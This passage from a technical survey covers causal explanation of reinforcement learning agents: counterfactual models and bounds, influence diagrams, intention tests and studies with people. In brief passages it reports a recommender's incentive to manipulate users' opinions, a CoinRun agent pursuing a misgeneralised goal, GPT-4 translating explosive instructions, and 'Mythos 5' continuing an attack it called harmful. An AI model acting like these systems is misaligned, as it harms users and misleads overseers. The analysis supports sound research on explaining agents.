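The alternative action must raise the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. In the example, outcome 4 meets this condition and outcome 3 does not. The Gumbel-max model always satisfies it, because the noise stays fixed and another state can replace the observed one only if its log-probability rises by more.

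In the corridor example, stability implies shared luck. Success and failure are equally likely in both corridors, so both ratios are 1 and the failed trip would have failed in the south corridor too. If the south corridor worked 60% of the time, stability would put the chance of success there at 20%, while the full range of possible answers runs from 20% to 100%. When there are only two outcomes, stability always gives the end of the range at which the fewest results change. That is correct if a locked door caused the failure, but wrong if a cleaner's cart did. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot test assumptions of this kind.

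Stability does not single out the Gumbel-max model either, since other models satisfy it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a further argument for the model from the theory of choice. Suppose a chooser gives every option a fixed score plus independent noise and takes the option with the highest total. If the resulting probabilities have the form that language models use for their next word, the noise must be Gumbel noise. This is a fair reason to use the model for an agent that picks words, but not for a patient's recovery, which is not a choice among scored options. Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, instead choose the model whose estimates vary least, which gives no reason to think the estimates are right.

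*Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* (2022) raises another objection, which is that stability allows a better treatment to make an individual worse off. Suppose untreated patients have a bad, fair or good outcome with probabilities 20%, 60% and 20%, and treated patients with 10%, 10% and 80%. If an untreated patient had a fair outcome, stability allows that the same patient would have had a bad outcome with treatment, because treatment cuts the chance of a fair outcome to a sixth but only halves the chance of a bad one. The Gumbel-max model gives this a probability of about 3%.

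If doctors know that a treatment harms nobody, they can include that in the calculation as an assumption called pathwise monotonicity. *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024) reports that such assumptions are easy to add and often greatly narrow the range of answers. But the assumption would be false for a drug that helps most people and causes a rare allergic reaction.

The choice of model also affects the division of responsibility among several agents. Triantafyllou and Radanovic use the Gumbel-max model to sample noise that fits the recorded actions, so the agents' responsibility scores could change under another model that fits the same data.

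### Therapy sessions and sepsis

Tsirtsis and colleagues tried their method on data from a clinical trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. They kept the 73 of 77 patients who had attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The state was the severity of the patient's symptoms on a five-level scale, and the action was the session's theme, which the therapist chose from eleven options. Lower severity earned a higher reward.

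With three changes allowed, most patients would have done only slightly better, though the expected improvement exceeded 3% for a fifth of them. Tsirtsis and colleagues infer that most therapists' choices were almost optimal in retrospect. No patient could have done worse, because the program can always keep the recorded sessions unchanged.

They examined one patient with an expected improvement of 9.5%. The recommended changes clustered around three sessions, the first of which came when the patient had begun to get worse after a partial recovery. The program often replaced work on the patient's thoughts (cognitive restructuring) with planned activities (behavioural activation). A psychologist who had worked on the trial found this sensible, because cognitive restructuring is very hard when symptoms are severe.

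Her opinion supports the advice as general practice, but it is much weaker evidence that this patient would have improved. The data are also thin, with at most 73 × 20 = 1,460 sessions for 55 combinations of severity and theme, or about 27 per combination. Therapists also know far more about a patient than a severity score. If they tend to choose cognitive restructuring for patients they can see are recovering, the table will make the theme look responsible for a recovery that was already under way. Tsirtsis and colleagues do not claim to have found malpractice, and they say that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on the causal model.

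The sepsis example in Oberst and Sontag shows how wrong such a calculation can be. They simulated patients with four vital signs and a physician who saw everything. They then trained a policy on 1,000 recorded treatments, with the patients' glucose level and diabetes status hidden. The policy was worse than the physician, but it looked better both in the counterfactual trajectories and under standard methods of evaluating a policy from recorded data. According to the calculation, the policy would probably have prevented the deaths of about 10% of the patients.

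In one of these cases, the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The simulator discharged patients only when all four vital signs were normal and treatment had stopped. Because glucose problems were fairly rare, stopping treatment in the data usually led to discharge once the other three signs were normal. The noise could not correct for this, because the model draws new noise at every step, while a patient's glucose can stay low for several.

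This failure came from an error in the transition table, not from the choice between models that fit the same experiments. Oberst and Sontag present counterfactual trajectories as a way to find such errors. The program picks out the patients for whom it predicts the most surprising rescue, and a doctor checks their charts. A doctor who saw the glucose readings would reject the prediction. This use makes sense even if the trajectories are often false, provided the charts contain what the model left out.

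### Bounds over all compatible models

An analyst can compute the lowest and highest answers that any compatible model gives, instead of choosing one model. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) does this for every transition in a run.

Let p be the probability of the recorded transition and q the probability of the imagined one. The recorded transition takes up a share p of all the possible noise, and the imagined one a share q. Their overlap determines the counterfactual, and a table of probabilities says nothing about the overlap except its limits:

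lowest answer = max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p)

highest answer = min(1, q / p)

Their example has three states and one action. From state 0, the process moves to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From state 1, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. In the recorded step, the process moved from state 0 to state 1. Where would it have gone if it had started that step in state 1?

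| Next state | Ordinary probability | No further assumptions | Gumbel-max | Stability and monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 to 1 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

For the third column, p is 0.4. The noise that produced the recorded move makes up 40% of the total. The noise that leads from state 1 to state 0 also makes up 40%, and the two portions could overlap completely, partly or not at all. So the probability of state 0 can be anything from 0 to 1, and the remaining probability belongs to state 2.

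The Gumbel-max model gives 0.35 and 0.65 because the recorded outcome was state 1, which means states 0 and 2 had lower scores. This rules out their highest noise values. The less likely of the two more often needs high noise to be selected, so ruling out those values lowers its probability more.

Lally and colleagues object that states 0 and 2 were equally likely in the recorded situation and neither occurred, so the record favours neither. In their view the ordinary probabilities should stay as they were. They propose an assumption called counterfactual monotonicity, which has two parts:

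- The outcome that occurred cannot be less likely in the imagined case than its ordinary probability there.
- An outcome that could have occurred but did not cannot be more likely in the imagined case than its ordinary probability there.

The second part limits state 0 to at most 0.4 and state 2 to at most 0.6. The two must add up to 1, so they are exactly 0.4 and 0.6. The stability condition does not affect this result because state 1 cannot be reached from itself, so its ratio is zero and the condition excludes neither alternative.

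#### How plausible are the two assumptions?

Under both assumptions, luck favours the same outcome whatever the agent does. This often makes sense, because bad weather slows a vehicle on every road, and a patient with a strong constitution may recover under several treatments.

Monotonicity and stability make much less sense as assumptions when the obstacle can be in only one place. Suppose a goalkeeper dives left or right equally often and saves every shot on the side he dives to. A striker shoots left and the goalkeeper saves it. A shot to the right would have scored, but monotonicity gives that outcome a probability of at most 50%, and stability gives it zero. Such cases are common in games like StarCraft, where an army defending one base is not defending another.

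Lally and colleagues defend monotonicity on the principle that observations should update beliefs, but this principle does not determine the direction of the update. For example, seeing the goalkeeper dive left should raise confidence in a shot to the right. In the three-state example, 0.4 and 0.6 are reasonable guesses for somebody who knows nothing more, but the calculation presents them as a range of zero width. An analyst would be better informed by seeing both the single numbers and the range from 0 to 1.

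Analysts can drop either assumption if an expert thinks it does not hold. Lally and colleagues also argue that the assumptions exclude few models, because they hardly change the average width of the bounds. In a very random version of GridWorld, a navigation task, the average width was 0.646 with no assumptions, 0.638 with stability and 0.552 with both. In a simulated sepsis task, it was 0.140, 0.140 and 0.138. But the average can barely change even when the width for some transitions falls from 1 to 0. The averages also leave out transitions with an upper bound of zero, so they omit any outcome that stability rules out.

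#### Planning for the worst case

Junzhe Zhang and colleagues' general method for computing such bounds searches over every way noise could map states and actions to next states. The therapy data, with 5 states and 11 actions, would have 5⁵⁵ such mappings, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Lally and colleagues prove that each bound in a Markov decision process reduces to a short formula like the two above. Across five tasks, computing the bounds was 4 to 251 times faster than sampling from the Gumbel-max model.

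Given these bounds, a program can search for the changes to the agent's actions that give the best result under the least favourable probabilities. In the more random GridWorld, the resulting policy kept to the recorded actions unless a change was guaranteed to bring an improvement. The Gumbel-max policy sometimes earned more there and sometimes far less. In the sepsis task, for a run that had ended in catastrophe, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average, though neither policy reliably improved on the recorded run.

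### Probabilities estimated from data

The bounds so far assume that the analyst knows the transition probabilities exactly. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti removed this assumption in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026). They put a confidence interval around each estimated probability and compute counterfactual bounds that hold for all transition probabilities within the intervals. If the intervals contain the true transition probabilities with 90% confidence, the bounds contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least 90% confidence.

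The method was tested on a more predictable version of GridWorld. The table shows the average bounds on the return that a good policy would have earned in 100 runs recorded under a worse policy.

| Simulated runs used to estimate the probabilities | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Exact probabilities known | 249 | 387 | 138 |

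A hundred times more data removes 67 points of width. More runs would not remove the last 138 points, because they come from not knowing the causal model. With a million runs, those 138 points make up 93% of the total width.

The policy's true expected return, 333, lies inside every range. This is a good check for mistakes in the method, but it cannot show which causal model is right, because every compatible model gives counterfactual returns that average to the policy's ordinary expected return over enough recorded runs. The Gumbel-max model passed the same check in the earlier paper.

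Lally and colleagues then compared policies by their worst-case return across all compatible models that satisfy stability and monotonicity. The policies in the last two columns used probabilities estimated from 100,000 runs.

| Task | Best achievable worst case | Policy based on bounds | Policy based on Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, more predictable | 283 | 283 | 227 |
| GridWorld, more random | −21.1 | −21.9 | −56.6 |
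| Frozen Lake (navigation) | 34.7 | 34.6 | −4.8 |
| Aircraft (control) | −11.1 | −24.6 | −78.3 |

Having to estimate the probabilities barely worsens the results of the policy based on bounds, except in the Aircraft task. Its lead over Gumbel-max is less surprising, since the program chose it for its worst-case performance, which is also what the test measures. The figures show how much an analyst could lose by trusting the Gumbel-max model if it is wrong, but not how often it is wrong.

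The later paper also addresses how many actions had to change, which Tsirtsis and colleagues left open. It defines a minimal robust intervention as the policy that changes the fewest actions while still reaching a chosen threshold of expected return in the worst case. This resembles an actual cause, the smallest set of facts on which an outcome depended, but it requires the outcome to improve on average and under every model considered. Reversing the test shows which actions a success depended on.

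In one GridWorld run, the agent walked into a fire. If it had changed one action and turned back towards the start, it would have avoided the fire in most imagined runs but reached the goal in none. With two actions changed, it would have reached the goal in more than 60% of them. The number of actions to blame therefore depends on the foil, the alternative outcome named in the question. Fewer actions explain why the agent burned rather than survived than why it burned rather than reached the goal.

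The Gumbel-max model often gave fewer changes than were needed to guarantee the result, especially in the more predictable GridWorld and the Aircraft task. An engineer who relied on it might conclude that one bad decision caused a failure, when other models that fit the same data would require two or more changes. But if the Gumbel-max model were true, the smaller number would be correct, and an engineer who used the larger one would blame actions that made no difference.

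The guarantee can also lead to too many changes, because the program bounds each transition separately and its worst case may combine probabilities that no single causal model could produce. The guarantee covers only tasks with a finite list of states, where no hidden variable affects both the actions and the results. Bounds computed from the sepsis records would not have helped the patient with low glucose, because every model they covered lacked the variable that mattered.

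## Explaining behaviour by the agent's goals and beliefs

"It recharged because robots with low batteries run flat" explains the delivery robot's choice only if the robot wants its deliveries to succeed and expects a low battery to spoil them. Here, "wants" and "expects" mean that the choice depends on what counts as success for the robot and on the risk estimate it learned in training. They need not imply a mind. A causal model of the battery can be completely correct even if one of these conditions fails.

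The first condition fails in CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) describes experiments by two other groups. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. A causal graph of the training levels would correctly include an arrow from running right to getting the coin, but "it ran right to get the coin" would be a false explanation even in those levels.

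The second condition fails for a blackjack agent that Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, trained on a small, fixed set of recorded hands. The agent overestimated its chance of going bust (exceeding 21 and losing) if it drew another card, so it stopped drawing too early. A correct model of the cards can't explain this caution, which came from the agent's mistaken estimates.

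### Influence diagrams and incentives

A causal influence diagram adds the agent's goal to a causal graph. It has decision nodes for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent observes the variable before choosing. Like the reward variables in action influence models, utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. The decision has no equation until somebody supplies a policy, which turns the diagram into an ordinary structural causal model.

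Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to work out which variables an optimal agent would use its decision to control. One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. Its diagram has these arrows:

- The user's original opinions affect the system's model of the user, which the system observes when it chooses posts.
- The original opinions and the posts both affect the user's later opinions.
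- The posts and the later opinions both affect clicks.

A diagram allows an incentive to control a variable X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The path from posts through later opinions to clicks meets this condition, so the system may have an incentive to change people's opinions. It has no incentive to control their original opinions, because no arrows lead from the posts to those opinions.

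The formal definition compares two expected utilities. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

Here U_{X_d} is the utility if X takes the value it would have had under d, while everything else still follows from the decision actually made. Suppose a user with moderate opinions clicks on half of all posts. Polarising posts harden the user's opinions, after which the user clicks on 80% of them, so the best policy shows polarising posts. If the system still showed these posts but the user's opinions stayed as they would have been with neutral posts, the click rate would drop from 80% to 50%. The system therefore gains clicks by changing the user's opinions.

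The path test needs none of these figures, so it works even when nobody knows them. But a path shows only that the incentive exists in some model with this graph, not that the actual system has it or how strong it would be. The analyst also has to know the graph. The test covers a single decision, although choosing a whole policy can count as one.

The most important assumption for explanation is that the agent is optimal for the utility in the diagram. The designers of CoinRun would have drawn the coin as the utility node, and by the test, the agent would have had an incentive to reach it. An influence diagram of a trained agent therefore describes what the training rewarded, which may differ from what the agent pursues.

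### Testing whether a policy would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A stone that happens to block a pipe does not aim to stop the water, and it fails this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and steps left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse steps right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The experimenter then changes one of the two probabilities and lets the mouse learn about the change over many trials.

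| Ends up where it steps | Cheese on the right | Right finds cheese | Left finds cheese | Best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |

Kenton and colleagues represent such changes by giving every variable a second node, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mouse's mechanism is its rule for choosing a step. If this rule changes when the mechanism for the ice or the cheese changes, the graph has an arrow from that mechanism to the rule.

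A further experiment separates the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it by making the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Finding the cheese affects nothing further in the model, so the algorithm labels it as the utility and the step as the decision.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under strong assumptions. After every change, each agent must choose optimally in every situation, and it must not switch between equally good rules without a reason. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. The result also depends on the list of variables. If the list omitted the cheese, the procedure would label the mouse's position as the mouse's goal.

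Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep following its rule if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. A reinforcement learning policy is generally not an agent either once training has ended. The policy and its training process together do count as one, because retraining in a changed environment would produce a different policy. An engineer could apply the test to the delivery robot by retraining it in a building where low batteries never run flat. If the new robot no longer recharged when its battery was low, the risk of running flat would explain why training produced the original rule. This would not show that the finished rule contains any estimate of that risk.

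Considering mechanisms also reveals a problem with influence diagrams. Everitt and colleagues propose to remove the recommender's incentive to change opinions by rewarding it for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user. In the new diagram, no path runs from the posts through later opinions to the utility. But if engineers fit the click model to past behaviour, it may include the effect of earlier posts on people's opinions. A change in how posts influence people would then change the predictions, and through them the recommender's policy. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the predictions must concern the original user, but the diagram is the same whether or not they do. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path test is reliable only if the mechanism of every non-decision variable is independent of other mechanisms.

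*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that their definition does not specify what makes something a mechanism. An analyst can describe the same system with mechanism nodes or with ordinary variables, and the algorithm finds an agent in the first description but not in the second. The paper also calls the algorithm theoretical rather than practical.

### Intention

An agent's action usually has many effects, but only some of them are reasons the agent took it. Ward and colleagues propose a test for these. Under this test, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

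When the delivery robot's battery is low, recharging is worth 9 points and setting out is worth 5. Setting out would be worth 10 points if the battery were guaranteed to be full, so the full battery is an intended outcome of recharging. Suppose recharging also turns a lamp green. Setting out would still be worth 5 points if the lamp were guaranteed to turn green, so the green lamp is a side effect.

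Some actions need several reasons at once. In one of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. The definition therefore allows a set of outcomes, provided that no smaller set would do. It also restricts the guarantee to particular settings of the noise. For a policy π and an alternative π̂, the main condition is

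E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with the outcomes Y fixed as they would be under π in the settings W]

and both Y and W must be as small as possible. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. They also prove that the path test for incentives works for intention.

Applying this definition requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utility, which are hard to find in a neural network. A second, behavioural version requires neither, because the analyst guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent's policy changes. The two versions agree if the agent chooses optimally after every possible intervention and departs from the alternative policy only for a strictly higher utility. The analyst and the agent must also share a causal model.

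Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to CoinRun. The first agent still headed for the end of the level when the coin was placed directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its course, so it intended to get the coin.

The first result has another possible explanation. A network that had always seen coins beside the end wall might fail to recognise one anywhere else, and would then ignore the coin whatever its goal was. The test excludes this explanation only if we assume a shared model.

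The same difficulty arises with language models. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the extra sentence named the explosive, or that the sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. The sentence was meant to guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive, but it also gave GPT-4 new information, and its wording alone may have triggered the refusal.

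#### A wrong goal or a wrong belief?

Many combinations of goals and beliefs can produce the same choice. Suppose the robot recharges even though the true risk of running flat on a low battery is only 5%. Setting out would be worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 points, more than the 9 for recharging. The robot may believe the risk is above 10%, or it may estimate the risk correctly but treat running flat as a loss of more than 10 points on top of the missed delivery.

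Raising the reward for a delivery can distinguish the two explanations. If a delivery is worth 50 points, recharging is worth 45. A robot that puts the risk at 20% values setting out at 0.8 × 50 = 40, so it still recharges. A robot that knows the true risk and counts running flat as a loss of 20 points values setting out at 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 20 = 46.5, so it sets out. This test works only if the robot responds to the new reward. A finished policy that does not take the reward as an input will do the same thing in both cases.

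### Recording expectations during training

Yau and colleagues record the agent's beliefs while it learns instead of inferring them from its behaviour. Standard methods keep only a value for each action, and different expected futures can have the same value. The robot's 5 points for setting out could represent either a certain 5 points or a 50% chance of 10.

The proof uses a small task in which two routes from the starting state both earn 2 points. The value of the starting state is 2 whichever route the agent will take, so nobody can recover the route from the value. The theorem covers tasks with more than one optimal policy. Without ties, an analyst with the full table of values and the rules of the game could follow the best action from state to state. That would show what the agent will do, but not what its training led it to expect, and the two differed for the badly trained blackjack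 agent.

Yau and colleagues therefore keep a second table, the belief map H, alongside the values. For each state and action, it contains the discounted number of times that the agent expects to visit every later combination of state and action. Each time Q-learning corrects a value, the program makes a matching correction to the map:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α (1_{s,a} + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a))

Here 1_{s,a} is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and zeros elsewhere, and a* is the action with the highest value in the next state. This is the Q-learning rule with a count of visits in place of the reward.

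The robot's map for recharging on a low battery would contain 1 for recharging now and 0.9 for setting out on a full battery one step later. Multiplying each number by its reward and adding the results gives 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, the value of recharging. Yau and colleagues prove that the map and the values always match in this way if both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action. Rewards in blackjack also depend on chance, so Yau and colleagues added separate states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

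In a taxi task, subtracting the map for the second-best action from the map for the best one gave a contrastive explanation. It revealed two different but equally good routes, which the values alone could not have shown.

A belief map is probably the most direct evidence available of where an agent's values came from, but someone has to decide to keep one before training starts. The guarantee also doesn't hold for neural networks, because their weights start at random. A second network then has to learn the map, and its errors may differ from those of the network that chooses the actions. Yau and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead to the wrong intention being attributed to an agent.

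The map records which states tend to follow an action under the agent's own policy. It is not a causal model either, because it does not record what the agent would expect if somebody intervened.

### What adaptable agents must have learned

Some recent theorems show what an agent must have learned to perform as well as it does. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent performs well after a wide range of changes to its environment, its policy must contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of that environment.

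Suppose a monitor guesses whether the robot's corridor is blocked, without looking, and earns a point for each correct guess. The corridor is blocked on 80% of evening trips. Somebody sets the time to evening on a share m of trips and clears the corridor on the rest. The monitor knows m but not which trips are which. The chance of a blocked corridor is 0.8m, so an optimal monitor switches its guess from "clear" to "blocked" when 0.8m passes 0.5, at m = 0.625. An observer who sees only the switch can calculate the chance of a blocked corridor in the evening, 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8, and so learn how the time of day affects the corridor. The general proof uses many such switching points to recover the whole graph and its probabilities, including those of variables that the agent never observes.

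The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must perform well under all mixtures of interventions that set or shift single variables without reference to the others.
- It must know which change has occurred, and the observer must know its utility function.
- The best policy must depend on the environment's probabilities.
- The agent's decision must not affect the environment variables that determine its utility.

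Under these conditions, an optimal agent's policy determines the causal model exactly for almost all environments. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the model recovered from its policy contains errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may miss the weakest causal arrows.

The last condition excludes the usual reinforcement learning task, in which actions change the state, so the theorem does not cover the delivery robot's effects on its battery. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the result, because this condition mainly simplifies the proofs. The first condition is harder to meet in practice. The CoinRun agent failed when just one coin was moved, so the theorem does not show that it had learned any causal model.

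### Extracting a world model from a general agent

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) later proved a related result for agents whose actions do change the state. The result covers a range of goals instead of a range of environments. The agent takes a goal as input and chooses its actions accordingly. A goal may be a sequence of up to n steps to complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

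The extraction method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. For example, an operator could ask the robot to make 50 trips on a low battery and to commit to either "at most k" or "more than k" of them ending with a flat battery. The robot succeeds if the result it commits to occurs, so a competent robot commits to the more likely one. If it switches from one to the other when k is about 25, the risk of running flat on a trip must be about 25 / 50 = 50%.

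For a transition with true probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 50 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.11 for a probability of 50%. For a probability of 1%, it is about 0.02, which is twice the probability. A robot can therefore meet the performance requirement without having learned whether a rare accident never happens or happens on 3% of trips. The theorem would be of little help to an engineer investigating such an accident.

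An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned any of the probabilities. Its choices show at most which of two actions is more likely to reach a state, and knowing this does not usefully limit either probability.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the error bound useless. The average error was still low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

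The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state, that there are finitely many states with fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last assumption excludes irreversible accidents, such as a robot's battery running out where nobody will find it. The method also needs an agent that accepts new goals. The delivery robot follows one fixed rule, so there is no way to offer it the choice between "at most k" and "more than k". *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) discusses theorems of this kind for decisions under uncertainty.

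Even perfect transition probabilities do not show which of two variables, such as the robot's full battery and its green lamp, affects the other within a single step. An agent can achieve every goal optimally without knowing this, but it may need to know it when the environment changes. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

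According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the meaning of "world model" is still surprisingly ambiguous, and even a policy can be regarded as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent "contains" a world model in the sense that an observer can calculate the probabilities from its choices. They do not claim that the agent uses them to plan. "The robot's policy encodes a 50% risk of running flat" is therefore a weaker claim than "the robot recharged because it estimated a 50% risk". Supporting the second would require finding the estimate inside the network and showing that changing it changes the action.

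### Reading causal beliefs from preferences

Both theorems recover a model of the real environment, which is possible only because the agent performs well in it. If an agent meets their conditions, an analyst can justifiably substitute the true causal model for the agent's own. But people often ask about an agent's beliefs because it has done something foolish. A model of the real cards, for example, leaves out the blackjack agent's exaggerated fear of going bust.

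Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, recover a decision maker's beliefs, whether or not they are true, from preferences between interventions. The interventions can be conditional, such as "if the battery is low, recharge it; otherwise do nothing". If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a causal model, with a probability for each setting of the noise and a utility for each outcome, under which the decision maker always prefers the intervention with the higher expected utility.

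A person's indifference between actions can reveal their causal beliefs. Suppose that, in a given situation, someone is indifferent between filling the battery and both filling it and setting the lamp to green. This suggests they believe that filling the battery turns the lamp green anyway, so setting the lamp adds nothing. But a person who did not care about the lamp, or about anything it affects, would be indifferent too. Preferences therefore do not always determine a single causal model, and Halpern and Piermont characterise when they do. Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, had already derived a unique causal graph from preferences. Halpern and Piermont also recover the equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes.

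Richens and colleagues object that theorems of this kind can assign beliefs and a utility to behaviour that involved neither, such as that of a policy that picks every action at random. They add that their own method would recover an agent's subjective model on the assumption that the agent has one and acts almost optimally according to it. This relaxes the requirement that the agent be right about the world, but it assumes that the agent has a subjective model, which the explanation is supposed to establish.

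A trained policy also provides much less information than Halpern and Piermont require. It specifies the action the agent would take in each state, but not how the agent would rank all possible interventions, many of which it could never carry out. A language model can be asked to compare interventions, but its answers may not match its behaviour, as when Mythos 5 called its attack harmful and continued it. The model may have believed the attack was harmful but cared more about finishing the task, or it may not have been acting on the belief it stated. Asking it for more preferences would not settle which goals and beliefs explain its behaviour.

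## What studies with people have found

Researchers have tested several of these explanations on people and measured success in different ways. Some asked participants to predict what the agent would do next. Others asked how much participants liked the explanation or trusted the agent. These measures are distinct from fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what produced the behaviour. Participants can't judge fidelity from a video and a few sentences.

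### Predicting the agent

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and divided them equally among four groups. Everyone watched five 15-second clips of the StarCraft agent. The first group saw only the clips. The second could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action, and received "relevant-variable" explanations, which name a variable that the action is likely to increase. The third received explanations from the action influence model, along with the matching part of the model's graph. The fourth group's graph also included the game's most basic actions.

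Participants then watched eight new clips and chose what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned nothing.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | Mean number correct out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 5.45 |
| Causal, detailed graph | 10.20 | 5.05 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 4.47 |
| None | 8.53 | 4.24 |

Somebody who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, and people without an explanation hardly did better. Causal explanations led to about one more correct prediction in eight. The improvement was statistically significant over both no explanation (p = 0.006) and relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034), although the confidence interval for the second comparison runs from 0.1 to 3.8 points. The detailed graph was not significantly better than no explanation or relevant-variable explanations,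 but it was also not significantly worse than the simpler graph, so the study doesn't show that detail does harm.

A causal explanation gives the agent's goal and several steps towards it, while a relevant-variable explanation gives one variable, so the study doesn't show which of these differences helped participants. The causal model also describes the game rather than the agent's policy, so participants may have learned how this version of StarCraft works and then predicted sensible play. Those predictions would fail for an agent that played strangely.

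*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) found a larger gain in a much simpler task. Its method trains extra networks alongside the agent, one for each source of reward, to estimate how strongly that source influences each state. A typical explanation is that the lower path passes near dangerous blue obstacles, so going up seems safer.

In one study, 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a goal. Everyone got the first prediction wrong, because the experimenters decided which objects were dangerous only after the guess. Participants then saw an explanation and made two more predictions.

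| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Average value of each path | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heatmap of values | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was significant. The experiential explanation also named the dangerous colour, the one fact participants needed for their next prediction. With the heatmap and the averages, they had to infer it.

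The CausalXRL study was smaller still, with eight participants who had each played strategy games for more than seven years. Each made one prediction with the causal graph and one without it. Without the graph, they could look back at earlier states and see importance scores for each feature. All eight were right with the graph, and four were right without it. Four people therefore did better with the graph and nobody did worse. Luck alone would produce that pattern one time in sixteen. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory and say they did not design the study for statistical comparisons.

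One test question was which of the agent's unit types would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy units. An arrow from the enemy's Heavy units to one of the agent's unit types would show the answer directly, so a correct answer may show only that the participant can read a graph. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that counterfactual explanations often contain the answer to the test question. They also note that people can sometimes guess an agent's next action easily, and that predicting single actions reveals little about an agent that takes thousands of them.

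### What people like in an explanation

Researchers can learn what people want from an explanation by having them write their own. For *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 30 people watched StarCraft agents and wrote eight explanations each. The researchers sorted the contents of these 240 explanations into ten categories, including causes, goals and uncertainty. Participants often mentioned a future action, which led to the distal model. The set-up may partly account for this, because participants had just predicted the agent's next action on the same page.

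A second study, with 90 participants, compared the distal model with two baselines in three scenarios: a battle, a search and rescue mission, and a building task shared with a human. The distal explanations did better overall on prediction and satisfaction.

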